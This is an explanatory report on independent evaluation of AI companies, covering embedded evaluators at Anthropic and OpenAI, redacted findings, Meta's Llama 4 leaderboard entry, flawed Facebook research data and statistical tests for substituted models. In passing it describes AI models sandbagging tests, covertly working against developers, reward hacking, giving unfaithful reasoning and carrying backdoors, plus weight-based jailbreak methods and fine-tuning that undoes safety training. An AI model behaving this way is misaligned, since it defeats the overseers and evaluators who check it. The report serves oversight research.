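- Evaluators must be independent and control what they write. AI companies must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
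- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms.
- They should have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors.
- They should be able to reach the company's board without hindrance.
- They should be free to publish, and safe from retaliation.

### What each company agreed to

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR the promised access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. Evaluators would instead see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. This is qualified transparency, although Anthropic chooses the evaluators.

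Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace. Akinai (2026), in Japan's Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. The company can still require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with the non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and narrower publication rights.

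OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.
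- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by cheating.
- Goodfire will use white-box access to help OpenAI monitor and correct its training runs.

Apollo and Transluce have published more about their terms than the other two. The table compares these with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
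|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, with access that Amodei called "ongoing" | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
| What they see | Nearly everything Anthropic's risk team can use | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, and transcripts of earlier runs |
| What the company can remove from reports | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
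| What they can say about removals | That they happened, and whether findings depended on the missing material | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Only Anthropic's arrangement comes close to the letter's condition on access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the results, which at least makes an unreasonable refusal visible.

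OpenAI approves staff individually, checking security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible for people who will see unreleased models, but a company could also use them to keep out a known critic. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take concerns to that committee directly, which satisfies much of the letter's demand for a route to the board.

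OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication, and it restricts the use of conversations with its staff. Apollo Research can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain its limits as an essential part of the pilot.

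These terms are better than OpenAI's earlier ones. A year earlier, outside testers needed the company's written approval to publish anything, according to contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Those contracts also treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, but it still cannot publish results about models that remain internal.

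The payment arrangements limit financial pressure on the evaluators. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first assessment, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI. Both companies cover the cost of running the models. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, though some declined, and promised that payment would never depend on the results.

A company has more influence because it can end the access or decline to renew it. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at its own discretion. Transluce's pilot will expire on its own, and Transluce intends to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with details still to be agreed. OpenAI will therefore know the pilot's findings before it has to commit to much of the fuller assessment.

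### METR's first report and the missing evidence

METR published its first results on 5 November. It had started work at Anthropic on 12 August, so about nine of its eleven weeks there came before the October announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

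METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Part of this evidence was an index combining Anthropic's scores on many tests. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The result therefore depended partly on METR's judgment about methods and on other evidence from inside the company.

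Readers could see little of that other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

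This is much better than the FTC's two-page explanation for clearing Google's search rankings in 2013, because readers know where the gaps are. They still have to trust METR about what the gaps contain. That trust matters more because much of the evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations, so another expert could have read it differently.

Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November asking for the full report and the missing information. A week later, the company refused to give the committee either. In the reply, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

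The risk of helping competitors is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a public body that can keep it confidential. The European Commission has access powers and secrecy duties under the AI Act, so it might be able to obtain what Byrne's committee could not.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the public needs to see the evidence because the science of evaluating AI risk is young. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and a company's training may simply have taught its models to do well on the available tests. An accountant can check a company's books against established rules, but an AI evaluator often has to decide what would count as evidence. Other researchers cannot improve the evaluators' methods if they see only the conclusions.

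### What this adds to input/output testing

Inside access is useful mainly because it lets evaluators study things that never appear in a model's public answers. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. METR also received a private version, which put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

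METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An auditor who could only send prompts to Claude would not have learned any of this.

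Embedded evaluators can also examine a model before its release, but outside testers have to wait for the public version. A model can cause harm earlier, while a company is still training it or using it internally. Apollo will study whether models have tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use, which requires OpenAI's own records. It can also compare checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, to find out when a behaviour first appeared.

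Some evaluators can read a model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. This helps them detect sandbagging, where a model does badly on purpose because it suspects it is being tested. If a model fails 40 out of 50 questions about hacking, the answers alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or hid it. Reasoning about avoiding a high score would be strong evidence that it hid the ability. The absence of such reasoning would be weaker evidence that it lacked the ability, because the written reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer, as Claude 4 Sonnet's did in the hiring tests.

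The public may learn little about the newest models. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, but the published results will cover only released models. If Transluce finds a serious fault in an internal model, the committee can act on it, but the public may not learn of it unless OpenAI releases the model or discloses the fault.

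### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

At the beginning of October, between the open letter and the first agreements, three safety researchers left OpenAI. The company said it had parted ways with them because they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) repeats the account of *The Wall Street Journal*'s sources, who said OpenAI had fired the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

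Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the researchers shared and whether they could have raised their concerns in another way. A company has to be able to stop its staff from passing secrets to anyone they trust. But an employee may know about a danger that management would prefer to keep quiet, and telling a safety organisation does less harm than telling a competitor.

The later agreements authorised some staff to talk to evaluators, but not privately. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This protects confidential information, but it also prevents an employee who fears losing their job from telling Apollo in confidence where to look. One solution would be to let any employee speak to an evaluator in confidence and apply the limits when the evaluator wants to publish. The evaluator would already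 be bound to secrecy, so the extra risk to the company would be small.

### Criticism and the companies' replies

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly compare it with what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx said interviews help outside researchers find their blind spots. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

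OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and request formal statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That is true, but the open letter had proposed a standard two months earlier, and OpenAI's terms do not meet the letter's condition on access.

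Companies have legitimate security reasons for caution. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds secrets from both Anthropic and OpenAI would be an attractive target. Having evaluators work on the companies' own devices reduces this risk and is better than withholding the material.

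A different objection to Anthropic's arrangement is that METR may be too close to the company. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Gyges says it will not, because METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

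*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds similar ties across the Forum's members. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, was previously OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Much of the members' money comes from donors connected to the industry. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it evaluates. But a donor who owns shares in an AI company could also benefit from a favourable report.

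Transluce will document its conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) criticizes the standard's employment check for missing recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. A longer disclosure form would easily fix the first two gaps. A rule against accepting a job at the company for a year or two after the evaluation would help with the third. OpenAI's protocol includes "cool off periods" alongside its disclosures of conflicts.

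An evaluator's wish to be invited back, which Bak-Coleman also raises, is harder to deal with. In its November report, METR questioned Anthropic's public account and disclosed the extent of the redactions, which is some evidence against the charge that METR flatters the company. The report does not show what METR would do if a finding threatened an important product launch. A contract of two or three years would help, because the company could not respond to one critical report by declining to renew a six-week pilot. Having someone other than the company appoint the evaluators would help more.

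Goodfire has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should read its findings as those of a technical partner rather than a watchdog.

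Even a fully independent report may not change what a company does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned before the pilot that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions. Publication puts some pressure on a company to act, and the pressure would be greater if the company pledged to answer each finding in public and give a date for any repair.

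### The White House accord and hired auditors

Anthropic also linked its October announcement to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies had signed on 29 September. The signatories promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its four agreements help fulfil this promise, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible.

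Because the promise mentions auditors as well as evaluators, a company might keep it by hiring an auditing firm. Such a firm does a different job from a public-interest researcher. Suppose people worry that a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice. An auditor of internal controls might check whether the company has a policy on eating disorders, whether staff tested the model against it, and whether they dealt with the failures. A researcher might instead open test accounts as a teenager and see what the chatbot recommends. The researcher could find bad advice even if the auditor was right that the procedures were good.

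Auditors and researchers also answer to different people. The company pays the auditor, agrees the scope and can choose another firm next year. The researcher chooses the question and needs nobody's permission to publish, but usually sees only the model's answers. METR falls between the two at Anthropic, because it takes no fee and writes its own conclusions but depends on the company for access. An older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. By 2026 Amodei was comparing the same role to bank supervision, although bank supervisors get their authority from the law and a bank cannot dismiss them.

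### Whom the agreements leave out

The agreements allow a few specialists to study a few dangers. OpenAI's first assessments focus on whether its models and safeguards behave as intended during training and internal use. METR's first assessment at Anthropic was about the speed of AI research. These subjects are important, and outsiders could hardly study them without the companies' help. But none of these assessments would reveal whether a chatbot misquotes the news, treats job applicants unequally or gives poor advice to lonely people.

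Academics who study such everyday harms generally have to use public accounts or the companies' researcher-access programmes. A sociologist who has studied hiring discrimination for ten years may know much more about it than the embedded evaluators, but lacks comparable access. The open letter asked companies to admit evaluators with a range of expertise and to let them investigate serious real-world harm. A company could meet that request by adding a university team to study, for example, its records of complaints about health advice.

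Journalists are harder to accommodate because a reporter who joined the programme would have to accept secrecy and redactions, and might then be unable to use the same facts if another source provided them. Many newsrooms would reasonably refuse. Reporters would gain more from a protected right to test the public product, and from embedded evaluators who publish enough detail for others to question their conclusions. Transluce says its own pilot cannot replace other forms of public oversight, and it supports wider access for other researchers.

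## Whether the tested system is the one the public uses

An evaluator or researcher who gets access from a company still depends on it to supply the right model or data. This can go wrong even if nobody is dishonest. Meta, which owns Facebook, has submitted one version of a model for testing and released another, left people out of a data set by mistake, and changed a feed while researchers were studying it.

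### The Llama 4 leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, which anyone could download. In the launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Meta reported that "an experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, scored 1417 on LMArena. LMArena is a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. It turns the votes into ratings like those in chess, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

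The Llama 4 model that Meta entered on the LMArena leaderboard was not the one that people could download. LMArena had no specific rule against customised models, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta did not explain that the score did not apply to the downloadable version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena then published over 2,000 of the head-to-head contests, in which the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena tightened its rules and said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters.

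LMArena also added the version that Meta had released. TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked 32nd, below many older models. Meta said that it experimented with many versions and that the one LMArena first ranked had been tuned for conversation. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but his account fits what LMArena found.

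The score of 1417 reflected voters' real preference for the experimental version's answers, but it gave little information about the model that developers were downloading. LMArena could score the released version within days because Meta had published its weights.

### The missing half of Facebook's American users

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook agreed to share data with academics through a research consortium called Social Science One. Its main data set covered every web link that users had publicly shared at least 100 times since January 2017. For each link, it gave the number of views, clicks and shares, broken down by users' age, gender, country and political leaning.

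Facebook admitted in September 2021 that the American part of the data, which researchers had used for about two years, was wrong. The company had included only users who engaged with enough political pages to reveal their leanings, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). This left out about half of Facebook's users in the United States. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the problem by comparing the data with Facebook's own published figures, as Andrew Feinberg reported in *The Independent*. By then at least 110 researchers had received the faulty data, according to a *Washington Post* article excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Nathaniel Persily, a former co-chair of Social Science One, called the error "a fundamental breach of promises".

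Allen, Mobius and colleagues had published an analysis of the data only weeks earlier, and they repeated it with the corrected data in an addendum (2022). They estimated what share of Americans' clicks on Facebook links in December 2018 went to false news, other news and everything else, and compared the results with those from a representative panel run by Nielsen, a market research company.

| Type of link | Nielsen panel | Facebook's original data | Facebook's corrected data |
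|---|---|---|---|
| False news | 2.5% | 10% | 7% |
| Other news | 24% | 38% | 36% |
| Not news | 74% | 52% | 57% |

The missing users clicked on less false news, so the mistake made Facebook look worse than it was, which is some evidence that it was an accident. Even the corrected data overstate false news almost threefold, because they leave out links with fewer than 100 public shares, and people are more likely to share false stories publicly. The 100-share rule distorted this estimate more than the mistake did. But Facebook had told researchers about the rule, so they could allow for it, as Allen and colleagues did, whereas they didn't know about the missing users until Giglietto noticed that the figures did not match.

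Researchers vetted under the Digital Services Act could face the same problem. The codebooks they receive would not help if the people who wrote them did not know that data were missing. A better safeguard is for companies to publish simple totals, such as the number of users in each country whose activity the data cover, so that researchers can check the data against other sources.

### An election study during emergency measures

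Facebook also took part in a large study of the 2020 US presidential election. Its authors included independent academics and Facebook employees, according to *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), an editorial in *Science*. The journal had published three of the study's papers in July 2023. In one of these, Andrew Guess and colleagues described an experiment that ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. They gave a random group of users a feed with the newest posts first and compared it with the feed that Facebook's algorithm produced for everyone else. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithm's feed. They concluded that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of problems such as growing political polarisation.

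During the experiment, however, Facebook made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. The paper did not report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, looked for their effect in the same link data that Facebook had given to Social Science One. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% in the period from election day, 3 November, to March.

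A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes could account for much of the 41% gap the paper reported between the two feeds, but not all of it. For every 100 untrustworthy items in the newest-first feed, the algorithm's feed contained 59. If the emergency changes cut the algorithm's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78, a gap of 22%. If they had an effect only from 3 November, which left 51 of the experiment's 91 days, the gap would be about 32%. The true figure could lie outside this range, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and an increase in election misinformation might also have affected the 24% estimate.

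Guess and colleagues had partly anticipated the criticism, acknowledging in their paper that another ranking system might have produced different results. This is a fair defence of the experiment itself, since random assignment made the two groups comparable and each saw the feed described. It is a weaker defence of the conclusion about algorithms in general, because readers wanted to know about Facebook's ordinary algorithm and could not learn from the paper that the company had altered it.

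Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows researchers are watching could change its algorithm to influence a study, though they do not accuse Meta of doing so. They also warn that outsiders still do not know when most of the 63 changes took effect. Guess and colleagues registered their research plan before they started, but Facebook did not have to register changes to its algorithm. A dated log of major changes would have let readers see the problem in 2023.

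Researchers can also run experiments without the company. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from New York University's research centre CSMaP, discusses a study that reordered the posts in people's feeds to see how this affected polarisation. The company has less control over such an experiment, but it can still change the feed that the researchers start from.

### Comparing samples of answers

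Outsiders can sometimes test whether a language model has been substituted. Many companies sell access to open models such as Llama through an API, and they may alter the model without telling customers. One common alteration is quantisation, which saves money by storing the model's weights with fewer digits. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a statistical test for such changes.

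The auditor chooses a set of prompts and collects two samples of answers, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the API. *P*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the trusted copy gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the API. The null hypothesis is that *P* = *Q* for these prompts, meaning that the trusted copy and the API are equally likely to give any particular answer. Individual answers prove little because a language model can answer the same prompt in many ways.

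The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are. The researchers counted the positions at which both answers have the same token, which is a word or part of a word. If each word is one token, "The cat sat down" and "The cat lay down" match at three positions out of four. The auditor averages this similarity over pairs of answers to the same prompt and calculates a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

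MMD = (average similarity within the trusted sample) + (average similarity within the API sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

Suppose each answer is 50 tokens long. Two answers match at 20 positions on average if both come from the trusted sample, at 22 if both come from the API sample, and at 15 if one comes from each. The MMD is then 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If both samples came from the same model, answers would match about as often between the samples as within them, and the MMD would be close to zero.

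To see how often chance alone would produce a statistic of 12 or more, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two new groups, recalculates the statistic and repeats this many times. If only 10 of 1,000 shuffles give 12 or more, the *p*-value is about 0.01, and the auditor can reject the hypothesis that the models are the same.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, it detected quantisation or watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made) in a median of 77.4% of trials. It detected the mildest form of quantisation much less often. The test also detected further training on just 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

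They then tested 31 commercial endpoints in summer 2024, covering four Llama models and nine providers. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's released weights. With a 5% false alarm rate, 31 faithful endpoints would produce one or two such results on average. Some endpoints' answers were further from the original model's than those of a different language model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

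A significant difference does not prove fraud or even a worse model, since the cause may be a watermark or a software error. The other 20 endpoints could also have passed despite a difference the test missed. Auditors must compare answers character by character if the models divide text into tokens differently. When the researchers did this, the test had only a 75% chance of telling a large Llama model from a much smaller one in the same family, which a provider might well substitute to cut costs.

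*DiFR* (2025) describes a later method by Zhu and colleagues in which the auditor sends each prompt to the API once and generates about 100 answers to it on a trusted copy of the model. The auditor then ranks the API's answer among the others by its probability under the trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. If they cluster at one end, that suggests the API is running a different model.

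These two methods compare overall patterns because the model's choice of words is partly random. *DiFR* distinguishes them from tests that use a shared random seed, the number that determines those choices. If the provider and the auditor use the same seed, a faithful copy should produce nearly the same text, differing only because computers round numbers slightly differently. This allows a much closer comparison, but the provider has to cooperate.

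All these tests need something trustworthy to compare against. For an open model, the auditor can download the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their leading models, so an outsider can only compare an API's current answers with its earlier ones. That would reveal a change, but not whether either version was the one an evaluator had examined.

### From the API to the product

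Most people use a chatbot through an app or website, which may add its own instructions, web search, memories of earlier conversations and safety filters, and may send easy questions to a cheaper model. The model can also change while keeping the same name. In 2025, for example, Willison noted that GPT-4o had "got another update in ChatGPT". An auditor who used GPT-4o through the API should not have assumed that its answers still matched those in the app.

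The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC avoided this problem by testing the free products. But typing questions into an app is slow, so a large audit usually needs an API. A sensible compromise is to run the full audit through the API and repeat a random sample of it in the app. The auditor should do both in the same period, particularly if the product can search the web, because its answers can change with the news.

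Suppose an auditor finds errors in 400 of 2,000 API answers (20%) and 60 of 200 app answers (30%). The gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 17. The auditor can conclude that the API results understate the app's error rate, but not by exactly how much. If the two rates had been equal, the interval would still have been about 6 points either way, so 200 app answers would have been too few to rule out a moderate difference.

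An exact test of whether *P* = *Q* is less useful here because the product's extra instructions will almost certainly change the wording, and an auditor who cares about errors does not need to detect formatting changes such as more bullet points. Gao and colleagues note that their method can compare answers on a single feature, such as whether each one is correct. This makes the test less sensitive to other changes but lets the auditor check whether the error rate differs.

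A company could also recognise an audit and treat it differently from ordinary use. Auditors can make this harder by using normal accounts, writing prompts like those of real users, and not announcing when they will test. These precautions often conflict with terms of service and with the registration a safe harbour might require. A company that offers researchers special accounts should therefore let them check some results through ordinary ones.

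### What tests of outputs miss

Casper and colleagues argue that even a perfectly representative set of outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter. Auditors may miss a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no harmful answers, an auditor can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful answers is below about one in 1,000. A chatbot that gives ten million answers a day could still produce up to 10,000 harmful ones a day. The test provides even less assurance against attackers, because they look for prompts that produce harmful answers.

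Black-box access also prevents an auditor from studying the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the model may have learned to refuse, or a filter may have blocked its answer. If only the filter prevented the answer, someone who stole the model could get it by running the model without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying fault.

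Auditors with access to a model's weights can calculate which small changes to a prompt would push it towards a forbidden answer. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using open models whose weights they had, and then found that the attacks also worked on the closed models. Auditors can also train a copy of the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability it seems to lack returns. Further training on a few examples has been enough to undo much of a model's safety training.

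The paper illustrates the value of internal evidence with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. To test whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics, a black-box auditor can only compare many conversations with conservative and liberal users. An auditor with white-box access could check whether any classifier can predict a user's politics from the model's activations. If none can, that would be much stronger evidence that the model does not treat the two groups differently. But methods for reading activations are imperfect, so a classifier may miss information that the model uses.

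Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. Auditors of public image collections, for example, found child abuse material that earlier checks had overlooked. The paper cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors of nuclear facilities, as a precedent for letting outsiders examine secrets on site.

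### The industry's case against opening the code

Google took the opposite view in the EU's 2021 consultation on its AI Act, claiming that there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

Google's *Recommendations for Regulating AI* argues that source code may reveal little about how a system works or why it made a decision, while disclosing it could help people abuse the system and put intellectual property at risk. Rather than recommend output tests alone, it proposes that qualified independent auditors regularly check a company's procedures, such as whether it has set clear goals and how it deals with problems.

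Industry groups have continued to oppose broad access to AI systems. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package AI* (2025) asks the EU to remove the AI Act's provisions on source code access. CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) calls the access in the Commission's draft rules on evaluating general-purpose models "unlimited and thereby clearly disproportionate". The Future of Life Institute supported the broad access powers because it wanted rigorous, independent evaluations.

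The software industry group BSA objected more narrowly to a provision in the draft that would have let the Commission order a company to switch off logs that could track its evaluators. BSA said the company would then be unable to check what the evaluators had done with its code and weights. That concern is reasonable, but a company that can read the logs during an evaluation can also learn the test questions. An independent body could keep the logs and release them only after the evaluation, or earlier if there were signs of a leak.

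### Where each side is right

Google's claim and the argument of Casper and colleagues are less opposed than they seem. Google compared output tests with source code. A language model's source code mostly describes how to train and run the model, while the model's behaviour depends largely on its weights. Even if Google is right that code is a poor guide to performance, this does not show that output tests are better than access to weights, training data and internal records.

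Output tests are the better evidence of what a system does to people. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring tool favours some names, or how often a chatbot misquotes the news, has to run the system on suitable cases. One well-documented failure also disproves a company's claim that such failures never happen. Casper and colleagues accept that black-box tests can show that a problem exists, so their criticism applies mainly to audits that conclude that a system has no problems.

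They are right about rare failures, hidden abilities and causes. No practical number of prompts can rule out a backdoor. Researchers could see from Facebook's link data that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by 24%, but they would have needed Facebook's internal records to find out which of the 63 changes caused the fall. Google's "always" is therefore too strong, even for source code, which can settle narrow questions such as whether a ranking formula gives extra weight to a particular kind of post.

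However, deeper access does not solve the problem that Llama 4 illustrated, because an auditor could spend months studying a model's weights while the company served the public a different version. Someone still has to check that the two match, and the easiest way is to compare their outputs. Google's own paper suggests archiving snapshots of AI systems and treating results as reproducible if the distribution of outcomes stays the same, which is essentially the hypothesis that Gao and colleagues test.

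An evaluator inside a company could therefore save the examined model's answers to several hundred prompts, along with its exact settings. After the release, the evaluator could send the same prompts to the public API through an ordinary account and compare the two sets of answers. The prompts should stay secret so that the company cannot prepare for them. If the company later updates the model, the evaluator could repeat the test to see whether the old findings might still apply. The test would cost little, and the evaluator could publish the result without revealing company secrets.
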